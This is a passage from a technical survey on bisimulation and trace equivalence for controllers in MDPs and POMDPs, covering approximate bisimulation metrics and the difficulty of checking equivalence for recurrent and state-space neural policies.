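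In a fully observed MDP, bisimilar states can fail to be trace equivalent, even though bisimilarity is usually the stricter condition. Suppose every step earns a reward of 1 and states t and t′ each lead only to themselves. State s leads to t or t′ with equal probability, and s′ always leads to t′. All four states are bisimilar because their rewards never differ. But an observer who records the state sees t in half of the runs from s and never from s′. Trace equivalence is stricter here because the observer records the names of states, which don't affect bisimilarity. If the observer records only which group of equal-reward states the plant is in, bisimilar states have equal traces, but states with equal traces need not be bisimilar.

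For POMDPs, Castro and colleagues compare beliefs instead of states. Both of their definitions require two related beliefs to give the same probabilities of rewards and of observations for every action. They differ in what has to hold afterwards:

- In a weak belief bisimulation, both beliefs must lead to each class of related beliefs with the same probability.
- In a strong belief bisimulation, whenever the same action and the same observation follow, the two new beliefs must be related again.

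The difference is whether the next belief must match on its own or jointly with the observation that led to it. Castro and colleagues illustrate this with a POMDP that has one action and equal rewards everywhere.

| Starting state | In half of the runs | In the other half |
|---|---|---|
| s | ω₁, then ω₃ forever | ω₂, then ω₄ forever |
| s′ | ω₁, then ω₄ forever | ω₂, then ω₃ forever |

From both s and s′, ω₁ and ω₂ are equally likely at the first step. Both states also lead with equal probability to a belief that predicts ω₃ forever or one that predicts ω₄ forever, so they are weakly bisimilar. They are not strongly bisimilar, because ω₁ is followed by ω₃ from s but by ω₄ from s′. Their traces also differ, since ω₁ followed by ω₃ has probability ½ from s and 0 from s′.

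We can read ω₁ and ω₂ as arrows and ω₃ and ω₄ as the two sides of a goal. From s, each arrow points to the correct side, and from s′, it points to the opposite side. Weak bisimulation ignores this link between arrow and side, which a robot in the maze has to remember.

Castro and colleagues prove that strong belief bisimulation coincides with trace equivalence. This resembles the earlier result for deterministic systems, because the action and observation together determine the next belief. The belief MDP is deterministic in this sense even though the plant is not. The result also helps explain the example of the two controllers that toss a coin early or late. Their closed loops are not bisimilar, but an outside observer who cannot see the result of the toss has equivalent beliefs about both.

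The proof assumes that the reward and the next observation are independent given the belief, which can be false if a hidden state influences both. Suppose that under one belief a reward of 1 always comes with observation x and a reward of 0 with y, while under another belief 1 comes with y and 0 with x, and that the future is otherwise the same in all four cases. If each reward is equally likely, the two beliefs satisfy the definition of strong bisimulation but have different traces. This problem does not arise for traces that contain only observations and actions.

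For such traces, the result also holds for controllers that react to what they observe, not just for fixed action sequences. The probability of a trace is the product of the controller's probabilities for its actions and the plant's probabilities for its observations. If the plant's probabilities are the same from two beliefs for every action sequence, then starting the same controller from either belief gives the same trace probabilities.

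Two beliefs can be compared in finitely many steps, even though there are infinitely many beliefs and traces. The probability of any trace under a belief is a weighted sum of its probabilities from each state, so it is linear in the belief. Castro and colleagues cite Littman and others (2002) on predictive state representations, which describe a state by the probabilities of future observations. In a POMDP with |S| states, at most |S| of these probabilities, if well chosen, determine all the others.

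### When a task forces a controller to remember

Beliefs are enough for optimal control, but a controller that performs well might work in some other way. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) examines when a controller must distinguish two histories to perform well.

In the argument, an agent bets on future observations. A test T consists of a finite sequence of actions and a set W of possible observation sequences. The agent receives the test after some history h and reports whether it expects the observations to fall in W. The environment then carries out the actions, and the agent wins if it was right. The probability that the observations fall in W is p_T(h). The agent's regret is 1 minus the ratio of its probability of winning to the best possible probability, so an optimal agent has regret 0.

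Now take two histories h and h′ that end with the same observation, and a test on which they call for confident but opposite bets:

p_T(h) ≥ ½ + γ and p_T(h′) ≤ ½ − γ,

for some γ between 0 and ½. Let q be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of histories and a randomly drawn test have this property and that the agent's memory is the same after both histories. Nayebi proves that

average regret ≥ q · c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

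The average is over the same distribution of pairs and tests. If the agent has the same memory after h and h′, it bets on W with the same probability x after both. Betting on W is wrong after h′, and betting against W, which has probability 1 − x, is wrong after h. The two probabilities of a wrong bet add up to 1, and each wrong bet adds at least c(γ) to the regret, so the average regret over the two histories is at least c(γ)/2.

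In a version of the maze whose single arrow is correct with probability 0.8, the test "turn left and observe the goal" at the junction succeeds with probability 0.8 after a left arrow and 0.2 after a right arrow. This gives γ = 0.3 and c(γ) = 0.75. If every pair and test are of this kind, an agent that forgets the arrow has a regret of at least 0.375. An agent that guesses has exactly this regret, since it wins half of its bets while the best agent wins 80%, and 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375. If only a tenth of the cases are of this kind, the bound drops to 0.0375, so an agent with an average regret of 0.04 might have forgotten the arrow entirely.

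The theorem assumes a finite POMDP and finite tests, but the agent's memory can be any function of the history, and the agent doesn't have to be optimal or deterministic. A stronger assumption is that we can ask the agent to bet. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, because an agent can commit to one of two plans before acting. However, a controller trained for a single task may have no way to receive a test, and to perform well it only has to remember what that task requires.

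Even if an agent bets perfectly, we learn little about how exact its memory is. Nayebi constructs two four-state POMDPs in which the best bet after a certain history is the same for every test, although the probabilities differ. We can estimate the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on W and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeating this for K different chances. If the agent's average regret is r, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For r = 0.01 and K = 10, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.15.

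Nayebi also shows that two agents' memory states correspond one to one on the histories in the evaluation if three conditions hold. Both agents' regret must approach zero on the same tests, neither agent may separate histories that call for the same confident bets, and the tests must be able to reveal every difference between confident bets. This result is close to a bisimulation but weaker, because the agents may still disagree when a bet is nearly even and the correspondence need not hold after the next observation.

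Cifuentes proves a different kind of necessity result. An agent's choices on many long goals can be used to estimate the plant's transition probabilities, even if all states look the same to the agent. This requires the agent to achieve at least a fixed share, greater than one half, of the best possible success probability for every goal. But these goals refer to hidden states, and the agent may achieve them without noticing. The optimal policy in the proof makes one choice at the start, based on the plant's probabilities, and then moves at random, storing almost nothing about the current run. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden plant if the goals referred only to observations.

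### Merging histories

The most direct way to find what memory a controller needs is to define equivalence on histories. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) calls a relation on histories a bisimulation if, for every action, related histories give the same rewards and the same probabilities of reaching each group of related histories. Relating each history only to itself satisfies this definition, so the useful relation is the largest one, which merges as many histories as possible. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) groups histories into causal states by the futures they predict and proves that histories in the same causal state are bisimilar.

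These groups resemble the memory classes of a fixed controller, but they depend on what the plant may do next rather than what the controller will do. There may be infinitely many groups. In the corridor with unreliable arrows, each value of d corresponds to a different chance of finding the goal on the left, so each value needs its own group. Two papers from 2026 obtain finite results by adding restrictions.

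*The Myhill–Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (Nixon, 2026) covers controllers with at most m memory states and runs of at most T steps. Two histories of the same length are equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities of future observations under every controller in the chosen family. Nixon proves that merging equivalent histories gives the unique smallest history-based model that preserves the observation probabilities for the whole family. If the controllers also know the time, the model preserves the expected value of every objective that depends only on observations and actions. For rewards that depend on the hidden state, Nixon gives only an approximate bound, which can be too loose to be useful. The paper is a single-author preprint, and several of its proofs are sketches.

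The number of groups is finite because there are finitely many histories of length T or less. In the corridor with unreliable arrows, d has t + 1 possible values after t arrows, so the number of groups grows with T. The exact calculation is also slow because the procedure lists every history and every deterministic controller. With two observations and T = 20, there are about 2.1 million histories. Nixon leaves open whether a faster method exists.

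Whether two histories are equivalent depends on which controllers are in the family. Nixon gives an example with two actions in which the controllers "always A" and "always B" do not distinguish two histories, but a memoryless controller that chooses at random does. The merged model can also keep two histories separate when no controller in the family can use the difference between them. In the maze with a reliable arrow, a one-state controller that always turns left reaches the goal after one arrow and a dead end after the other. The two histories are therefore not equivalent for m = 1, although no one-state controller can remember the arrow and turn accordingly.

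With more memory, the definition can separate histories that lead to the same belief. Suppose a lamp at the start of the maze is on or off at random and is irrelevant to both the goal and the plant. A two-state controller can store whether the lamp was on and turn left only if it was. Its future observations then depend on the lamp, so the two histories are not equivalent. The lamp matters only because the controller keeps its memory from the history. Resetting that memory after the history would remove the difference. But for controllers that have access to the time, the bound m would then have no effect, because even a one-state controller can perform any fixed sequence of actions, and such sequences already reveal every difference between beliefs.

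*Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts the plant instead of the length of the run. The plant's state has a visible part and a hidden mode, each with finitely many values. The visible part moves with probabilities that do not depend on the mode, and each visible step rearranges the modes in a fixed way. Rewards may depend on the mode, but the controller does not observe rewards during a run.

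The maze with the reliable arrow fits this description if the robot observes only which arm it has entered and not whether the goal is there. Another version has three arms and two kinds of door along the corridor. Passing a striped door swaps the contents of arms 1 and 2. Passing a dotted door moves the contents of arm 1 to arm 2, those of arm 2 to arm 3 and those of arm 3 to arm 1. If the arrow points to arm 1 and the robot passes a striped door and then a dotted one, the goal ends up in arm 3. In the opposite order, it ends up back in arm 1. A controller that only counts the doors of each kind cannot distinguish these cases, but one that tracks which arm holds the goal needs only three memory states, however many doors there are.

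Zhang and colleagues find the minimal memory in general by applying partition refinement to the modes under each observation, starting from groups of modes with equal rewards. The observation and the current group then form the state of an ordinary MDP, so the future no longer depends on the rest of the history. The controller needs as many memory states as the largest number of groups under any single observation, because it can reuse the same memory states under different observations. A finite-state controller with fewer memory states cannot be optimal if, at the observation with the most groups, every group can occur and no two groups share an optimal action.

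The initial group must also be available to the controller. If the arrow were unreliable, the controller would need a belief over the groups instead. The corridor with an unreliable arrow in every cell is outside this class of plants, because the robot's observations there depend on the hidden side.

Observation alone does not always reveal the groups. Zhang and colleagues construct two plants with different minimal memories that produce identical records, because the policy that generated the records never tries the action that would distinguish them. They therefore assume that their learning method can return the plant to an exact earlier state and repeat calibrated tests there. In an experiment similar to the example with the doors, the method had a 100% success rate with three memory states, after 216 calibration steps. Another learner, which stored the complete sequence of loops, visited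 about 1,005 memory states and succeeded in 69% of runs. A learner that only counted the loops succeeded in 54%. On pairs of histories that differed only in order, it was right about a third of the time, which is chance level for three options.

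## Bounding the difference when behaviour is only nearly the same

If a fault makes controller K choose the wrong direction once in a million steps, its closed loop is no longer bisimilar to the loop with H. Probabilistic bisimulation requires equal probabilities, so the faulty K fails the test just as a controller that always turns the wrong way does. *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation* (2011) points out that a specification often describes a perfect but impractical process, and that users accept a practical one that departs from it with negligible probability. Continuous outputs cause the same problem. A controller that rounds its motor speed to three decimal places is not bisimilar to one that doesn't.

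Exact equivalence is also fragile when an engineer estimates the plant's probabilities from data. Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2006) explain in *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* that a slight change in a model's numbers can completely change which of its states are bisimilar. Two states that behave identically in the real plant will therefore rarely do so in the estimated model.

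When two behaviours are only nearly the same, we can measure how far apart they are. For continuous outputs, the measure can be the largest gap between the two outputs. For random behaviour, it can be the probability that the traces differ or the difference in expected reward.

### A function that bounds the gap

A bisimulation function V assigns a number to every pair of states, one from each closed loop. *A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) describes it as a measure of how far two states are from being bisimilar. The approach goes back to work by Girard and Pappas on approximate versions of bisimulation for continuous systems. For systems that move in steps, V has to satisfy two conditions:

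- the gap between the outputs of x and y is at most V(x, y);
- if x moves to x′ and y moves to y′, then V(x′, y′) ≤ a · V(x, y) + e.

The factor a describes how the loops shrink or enlarge an existing gap, and e is the new error that each step can add. Applying the second condition t times gives

Vₜ ≤ aᵗ · V₀ + e · (1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹).

If a is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − a), so in the long run the bound on the gap approaches e/(1 − a).

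For example, suppose the robot is holding its position at the middle of cell 1, and let x be its distance from there. One controller removes a tenth of this distance at each step, so x′ = 0.9x. Another calculates the same correction but rounds it to the nearest 0.02, which adds an error of at most 0.01. With V(x, y) = |x − y|, the conditions hold for a = 0.9 and e = 0.01. The table compares this case with larger values of a, assuming that both loops start in the same state.

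| a | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | None |
| 1.05 | 0.126 | 26.1 | None |

With a = 1.05, the bound is about 2,600 times the single-step error after 100 steps and more than 345,000 times after 200. The outputs do end up that far apart if every error has the same sign and the loop enlarges gaps by 5% per step, so the large bound is not just a weakness of the proof.

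The factor a belongs to the closed loop, so it can be below 1 even when the plant is unstable. For example, the plant x′ = 1.05x + u drifts away from 0 without correction. The controller u = −0.15x turns it into x′ = 0.9x, and a copy of the controller that rounds its output stays within 0.1 of the original. If the second controller instead replays a recording of the first one's actions, with the same rounding error, it doesn't react to its own position, and the gap grows by the plant's factor of 1.05. In an unstable plant, two controllers can therefore produce almost the same actions for a while and still end up far apart, unless both correct their own errors.

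### When an approximate bisimulation exists

The function V also yields a relation, which pairs two states x and y whenever V(x, y) ≤ e/(1 − a). The second condition guarantees that the successors of paired states satisfy the same inequality, so the successors are also paired. Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems*, define an ε-approximate bisimulation between deterministic systems as a relation in which every starting state of each system has a partner in the other, successors of paired states are again paired, and paired states are at most ε apart.

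The usual way to guarantee such a relation is to require that any two runs of the system converge at a rate that depends only on how far apart they start. For any ε above 0, a fine enough grid of states then gives a model that is ε-approximately bisimilar to the system. The grid is finite on a bounded region.

Coppola and colleagues show that convergence is not necessary. In the system x′ = 2x, the gap between two runs doubles at each step. But a run that starts between 1 and 16 leaves that interval after at most a few steps, so a small enough initial error stays small until then. For ε = 1, a model with 16 states is enough. Four regions of width 2 cover 8 to 16, four of width 1 cover 4 to 8, and so on down to four of width 0.25 from 1 to 2.

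No ε works on the unbounded interval from 1 upwards, because each number would need its own model state. If one model state represented two different numbers, both would have to stay within ε of the same model run, but the gap between them keeps doubling.

Letting the permitted error depend on the location solves this problem. If the error may be up to a third of the model state's value, one state can represent all numbers from 1 to 2, another those from 2 to 4, and so on. A variable error also saves states on the bounded interval. Coppola and colleagues consider a specification that allows an error of 0.5 at 1 and 3 at 13. A uniform bound must be 0.5 everywhere and needs 32 states, while a variable bound needs only 8.

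Coppola and colleagues prove their main theorem for systems in which two runs that start close enough together stay as close as desired forever, even if they never converge on each other. They claim in the abstract that all such systems have a finite approximate model, but the theorem and its corollary also require that either every run in a bounded region approaches one stable resting point or every run leaves the region. A robot that patrols a corridor forever does neither, so the result doesn't apply to it. Coppola and colleagues leave systems that settle into other patterns to future work.

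They also give an algorithm that proposes a model, searches for a state that violates the conditions and refines the model where necessary. On one two-dimensional example it needed 171 states, compared with 400 for a uniform grid. The search for violations takes most of the running time and slows as the number of dimensions grows.

### Controllers that rarely disagree

A gap between outputs is less useful when the outputs are discrete actions such as L and R, because neither is close to the other. We instead measure how often two controllers disagree. For random controllers, we compare joint runs, called couplings, in which both use the same random outcomes wherever possible. A coupling specifies how the two controllers' runs are paired without changing the behaviour of either controller. We assume that whenever the traces have agreed so far, the next actions differ with probability at most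 e.

As long as the controllers have agreed, the coupling can keep the plant in the same state in both loops. They agree for one more step with probability at least 1 − e, and for T steps with probability at least (1 − e)ᵀ. The traces therefore differ within T steps with probability at most

1 − (1 − e)ᵀ.

For e = 0.001 and T = 1000, this probability is 0.63, so two controllers that agree with probability 0.999 at each step can still produce different traces in most runs of a thousand steps. To keep the probability below 1% over the same number of steps, e has to be at most about 0.00001.

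The same argument bounds the difference in value. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards at step t can differ by at most 1, and only if the controllers have disagreed at one of the t + 1 steps so far. With discount factor g, the value gap is therefore at most

Σₜ gᵗ · (1 − (1 − e)ᵗ⁺¹) = 1/(1 − g) − (1 − e)/(1 − g(1 − e)) = e/((1 − g)(1 − g(1 − e))).

At g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, the bound is about 9.1, while the largest possible value is 1/(1 − g) = 100. Some plants reach the bound exactly. For example, if a plant gives a reward of 1 per step until the first wrong action and 0 from then on, a controller that makes a mistake with probability 0.001 per step loses about 9.1 in value.

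In most plants, a wrong action does less damage. Let C be the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause if the original controller takes over afterwards. If we replace the original with the faulty controller one step at a time, the replacement at step t adds at most gᵗ · e · C to the loss, so the total gap is at most e · C/(1 − g).

For the patrol robot, let the reward be one point for each step in cell 1. If K turns the wrong way in cell 1, the robot still reaches an end cell and returns to cell 1 two steps later, so it loses no reward. A wrong action in an end cell delays the robot by one step and reduces its value by g/(1 + g), or about half a point. With e = 0.001 and g = 0.99, the value gap is at most 0.05 out of 49.7. But a wrong turn in cell 1 has a lasting effect on the trace, because the robot then visits the two end cells in the opposite order from the original patrol until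 another fault occurs.

The plant can also be noisy. *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems* (Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) defines a relation that allows three kinds of error at once. The outputs and inputs of paired states may differ by stated amounts, and a coupling of the next states may leave the relation with probability at most ϱ. Here ϱ plays the same role as e above, so the relation lasts for T steps with probability at least (1 − ϱ)ᵀ.

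All three errors add up along a chain of relations. If a controller's output stays within 0.1 of a simpler controller's, and the simpler one's output stays within 0.2 of a third's, the first and third outputs are within 0.3 of each other. The failure probabilities add in the same way. An engineer can therefore simplify a controller in several stages, as long as the total remains acceptable.

Saharsh and colleagues use such a chain to replace a noisy system with a noise-free one and then with a finite model. They apply it to temperature control in a ten-room building, with one model for each room. Each model uses its neighbours' temperatures, which only have to be accurate to within a given tolerance. In a second test, with six to fourteen rooms in a ring, modelling all rooms at once stopped working beyond ten rooms, but the room-by-room method still worked.

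The step from noisy to noise-free, however, bounds only an average, which in the simplest case is the expected distance between the noisy and noise-free states at each time step. An expected distance of 0.1 could mean a distance of 100 in one run out of a thousand and 0 in all the others. The noise in their model is bounded, which limits how large such deviations can get, but the relation doesn't include that limit. Bounding the average of a higher power of the distance puts a tighter limit on how often large deviations can occur. If the average of the fourth power is at most 0.1⁴, the distance reaches 1 in at most one run out of 10,000.

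### Bisimulation metrics

So far, e has counted every disagreement equally, whether or not it matters later. A bisimulation metric also takes the consequences into account. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (2024) traces the idea to work by Desharnais and others from 1999 and calls such metrics "soft" extensions of bisimilarity. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup adapted them to MDPs in 2004. The distance d between two states satisfies

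d(s, s′) = maxₐ ( |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c · K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ),

where c is a number between 0 and 1 and P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state. The first part compares immediate rewards and the second compares what happens next.

K is the Kantorovich distance. One distribution over states can be turned into another by moving probability between states. Moving an amount of probability from state x to state y adds that amount times d(x, y) to a total, and K is the smallest total that any plan for moving the probability can achieve. Each plan is a coupling of the two next states, so K is the smallest expected distance between them under any coupling.

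Because K depends on d, d appears on both sides of the definition, but Ferns and colleagues show that exactly one distance satisfies it. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side, starting from d = 0 for every pair of states, converges to this distance. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c, so at c = 0.99 about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold. Two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, meaning that each action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of reaching each class of bisimilar states.

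If c is at least the discount factor g, the metric bounds the difference in optimal value:

|V\*(s) − V\*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

The proof is by induction on the rounds of value iteration, which starts with the value 0 everywhere and looks one step further ahead in each round. Suppose the inequality holds after n rounds. Moving probability p from x to y then changes the expected value by at most p · d(x, y), so the expected values of the next states differ by at most K. After another round, the values of s and s′ differ by at most the largest |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + g · K over all actions, which is no more than d(s, s′).

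Suppose a robot tries to dock, succeeding with probability 0.90 from state s and 0.91 from state s′. It earns 1 per step forever if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The distance between success and failure is 1/(1 − c), which is 100 at c = 0.99. Turning one distribution into the other means moving 0.01 of the probability over this distance, so d(s, s′) = 0.99 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.99. At g = 0.99, this exactly equals the difference in value between the two states. Exact bisimulation would classify s and s′ as different without measuring how much they differ.

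To compare two given controllers, one can apply the metric to their closed loops. A closed loop has no actions left to choose, so its optimal value is the value of its controller. However, the result depends on the reward. If the robot earns a point only for being in cell 1, then "in cell 1 and about to turn left" and "in cell 1 and about to turn right" have distance 0, because both lead to an end cell and back. To compare traces, the metric needs a penalty for different labels instead of the difference in rewards.

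A simpler alternative to K is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of individual states. It is quick to calculate but treats equivalent states as different. For instance, if one controller differs from another only in that it stores the result of a coin toss it never uses, the total variation between the two loops' next states is 1, its maximum, while the Kantorovich distance is 0.

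Ferns and colleagues tested several versions of the metric by merging nearby states of small MDPs and measuring the error in the optimal values. With a discount factor of 0.9, the full metric took 41 seconds to compute for a grid world of 36 states and did not finish for one of 100 states. Total variation took 6 seconds on the 100-state grid but gave poor values. An approximation based on ten sampled transitions per state and action took about ten minutes on that grid, and its values were almost as good as the full metric's where the two could be compared.

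### Compressing the history approximately

The same kind of bound applies when a controller replaces its full history with a summary. Patil and colleagues study this for policies that see only features of an MDP's state, adapting a concept that Subramanian and Mahajan developed for POMDPs. The summary Z must be updatable, meaning that the new summary depends only on the old one, the latest action and the new state. It must also support two predictions, whatever the history:

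- the immediate reward, with an error of at most e₁;
- the distribution of the next state, with an error of at most e₂.

Z is then an approximate information state. A designer can treat Z as if it were the state, calculate the best policy for this simplified problem and use that policy in the real plant. If e₂ measures the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities, the loss compared with the optimal policy is at most

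2e₁/(1 − g) + g · e₂ · D/(1 − g)²,

where D is the difference between the highest and lowest predicted reward. The error enters twice, because the simplified problem can misjudge both the optimal policy and the chosen one. The second term has the square of 1 − g in the denominator because a wrong prediction of the next state affects all later rewards, and it can happen again at every step. With e₁ = e₂ = 0.001, D = 1 and g = 0.99, the two terms are 0.2 and 9.9. Together they allow a loss of about a tenth of the largest possible value.

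The condition is demanding because it must hold whatever the history. One example is the controller in the corridor with unreliable arrows whose count of left minus right arrows is capped at 5 in either direction. After ten left arrows and then five right ones, its counter is at 0, although the goal is on the left with probability 0.999. After the mirror image of this history, the counter is also at 0, but the goal is almost certainly on the right. No single prediction fits both cases, so the worst-case error is close to its maximum. Yet fewer than one run in 50,000 begins with ten left arrows followed by five right ones. The bound is useless here even though the controller nearly always turns the correct way.

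Patil and colleagues train a recurrent network to produce the summary by minimising prediction errors on sampled runs. This reduces the average error, but the theorem requires a bound on the error for every history.

For some plants, a fixed-length window of past inputs and measurements summarises the history well. Toso, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Multitask LQG Control*, consider linear plants with Gaussian noise, where the controller sees the state only through noisy measurements. If the window is long enough, the best estimate of the state is a linear function of the window, so the window can serve as a fully observed state. This assumes that the measurements eventually reveal every part of the state. The maze with a single arrow violates that assumption because nothing in the corridor reveals the goal's side again.

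Toso and colleagues use a bisimulation function to compare plants. They train one controller for several similar plants, such as carts that balance poles of different lengths. The function measures how differently training on each plant would adjust the shared controller. This difference limits how close the controller can come to the best one for each plant.

### Rare and late failures

A small distance in value or trace probability can hide a serious failure. Two controllers might behave identically for 1,000 steps, after which the second always crashes and earns nothing more. With rewards between 0 and 1 and g = 0.99, their values differ by at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ × 100, or about 0.004 out of 100, because discounting gives so little weight to late rewards. A bisimulation metric with c = 0.99 discounts the crash in the same way.

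The bound on traces is weak for rare failures because it limits the absolute increase in an event's probability, not the relative increase. If e = 0.00001 and T = 1000, the probability of any event can rise by about 0.01. That hardly matters for an event that happens in half of all runs, but a failure that originally happened in one run out of a million could become about 10,000 times more likely.

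Even a tiny e may be too large when many copies of a controller are in use. If the one-in-a-million fault in K caused a crash each time, the value gap would be about 0.01 out of 100 at g = 0.99. But a fleet of 1,000 robots that each take a million steps a year would crash about 1,000 times a year.

An ε-approximate bisimulation between deterministic systems limits the gap to ε at every step of every run, so it does not have this weakness. If an engineer enlarges each obstacle by ε and the model's run avoids the enlarged obstacles, the real system avoids the original ones.

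For random systems, one can bound the probability of failure directly. Badings and Abate (2025), in *Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, extend alternating simulation to plants with both random noise and disturbances of unknown probability. For each real disturbance, the model must have one that leads to a matching distribution of next states, meaning that a coupling of the two distributions keeps the next states in the relation with probability 1. The relation is therefore exact, and the model accounts for inaccuracy by giving each transition a range of possible probabilities. If the model's controller meets a specification with at least a certain probability under the worst disturbances, the translated controller meets it with at least that probability in the real plant.

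This was tested on a simulated vehicle that has to reach a goal without entering unsafe areas, using a model with 320,000 regions. When the steering and drag parameters are known exactly, the vehicle succeeds with a guaranteed probability of 0.996. When each is known only to lie between 0.8 and 0.9, the guarantee is 0.995, although the number of transitions rises from 205 million to 354 million. With a range of 0.7 to 1.0, the model is too imprecise to give a useful guarantee.

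All 10,000 simulated runs succeeded in both of the first two cases. A failure rate of 0.4% would have produced about 40 failures, so the guarantee is probably conservative for the parameters in the simulation. One reason may be that the worst case allows the disturbance to change the parameters at every step, while in the real vehicle they stay fixed. Badings and Abate leave approximate versions of their relation to future work.

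## Assumptions that fail for neural policies

The proof that H and K patrol in the same way needed a six-row table. It assumed that both controllers had finitely many memory states and observations, that our descriptions of what each one remembers were correct, and that the closed-loop state contained everything affecting the next step. It also assumed that each step had one outcome, that we knew the plant and the starting state, and that the controllers' rules never changed. Neural policies can violate all of these assumptions. Some violations only make the check too slow, while others make its conclusion false.

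### A finite memory that is too large to search

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. At each step it computes a new hidden state and an action from the old hidden state and the observation, so it has the form of a Mealy machine. In the finite proof, the search for new pairs of states had to end because memory was finite.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a recurrent network with D hidden numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2ᵏᴰ states. With 256 numbers of 16 bits each, it has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ states, or about 10¹²³³. The theorems about finite controllers still apply, but no computer can list the states. Many of them may be unreachable or equivalent, but finding out which requires the same kind of search.

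Time is a bigger obstacle than storage. A program searching for a history on which two such networks differ can guess one observation at a time and store only their current hidden states, which take 8,192 bits in total. But the shortest such history could in principle have almost 2⁴⁰⁹⁷ observations.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, study whether any input makes a state-space model accept. These models are recurrent networks whose hidden state changes by a linear rule. An equivalence check would also answer this question, because a model that accepts nothing is equivalent to an automaton that always rejects. With a constant number of bits per value, the problem is PSPACE-complete for diagonal models, in which each hidden number has its own multiplier. If the input can have at most n symbols, and n counts towards the size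 of the problem, it is NP-complete. A length limit helps, but the worst case remains hard.

The proof method itself doesn't need a list of states. Suppose a network has one hidden number h between −1 and 1, which it updates as follows:

- in cell 0, h′ = 0.1h + 0.9;
- in cell 2, h′ = 0.1h − 0.9;
- in cell 1, h′ = 1.2h, cut off at −1 and 1.

The network moves right if h′ is positive and left otherwise. We pair h with H's bit R if h is at least 0.5, and with L if h is at most −0.5. In cell 0, h′ is always at least 0.8, and in cell 2 it is always at most −0.8. In cell 1, paired values move further from zero or stay at the limit. These three checks cover infinitely many values of h and prove that the network and H choose the same actions after every history, if h starts at −1. For a trained network with 256 hidden numbers, someone first has to find regions for which such checks hold.

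### Undecidability in exact arithmetic

If the hidden numbers can have unlimited precision, the search for new pairs may never end, and no other algorithm can decide equivalence in every case. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove this for recurrent language models with one hidden layer, rational weights and the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. No algorithm can decide, for every such network and every deterministic probabilistic finite automaton, whether the two assign the same weight to every string.

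The proof uses an automaton with one state and one symbol, a. At each step it stops or adds another a with equal probability, so a string of n symbols has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The network imitates this automaton while simulating a given Turing machine in its hidden state. One neuron stays at 0 until the Turing machine halts, then changes the output. The network and the automaton are therefore equivalent exactly when the Turing machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) gives a similar proof for two recurrent language models.

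The simulation stores the Turing machine's tape in the digits of the hidden numbers, using two bits per symbol. A sixteen-bit number can hold only eight symbols, so the construction doesn't work on a network with fixed precision. However, Alsmann and Lange show that the acceptance problem for state-space models is undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

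Marzouk and de la Higuera also examine easier versions of the problem. The problem becomes decidable if the comparison covers only strings up to a given length, but it is EXP-hard when that limit is written in binary. If both models define valid probability distributions, an algorithm can decide whether they differ by more than c on any single string. It compares strings one by one until the unchecked strings have a total probability below c under each model, so none of them can differ by more than c. With a length limit, this approximate comparison is NP-hard, even for a network that stores each value in two bits.

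All these results concern the worst case. The network with one hidden number has a short equivalence proof that also holds in exact arithmetic.

### What networks can remember at finite precision

Some papers describe recurrent networks as equivalent to Turing machines, and others as equivalent to finite automata. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) explains that each description is correct under its own assumptions about arithmetic. A proof about a network in exact arithmetic may therefore fail for the program that runs the network.

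Suppose a network sets its hidden number to 1 at the left end of the corridor and to −1 at the right end. It halves the number in every inner cell, and moves right if the result is positive. In exact arithmetic, this network matches H in a corridor of any length. In the standard sixteen-bit floating-point format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, and half of it rounds to 0. A robot coming from the left end can therefore cross 24 inner cells, but in the 25th its hidden number becomes 0 and it turns back.

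What a network can remember depends on how its bits are divided into numbers, as well as on how many bits it has. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) shows that a one-layer state-space model with w numbers of p bits each cannot always be replaced by one with a single number of w · p bits, or vice versa. The figure of 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ is therefore only an upper limit. If the model can write intermediate text while it reads its input, only the total number of bits matters.

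*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts memory tasks into four levels, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a program:

1. setting a value once;
2. overwriting it with a new value;
3. calculating the new value from the old one, as a counter does;
4. changing variables in ways that depend on each other without restriction, such as arbitrary swaps.

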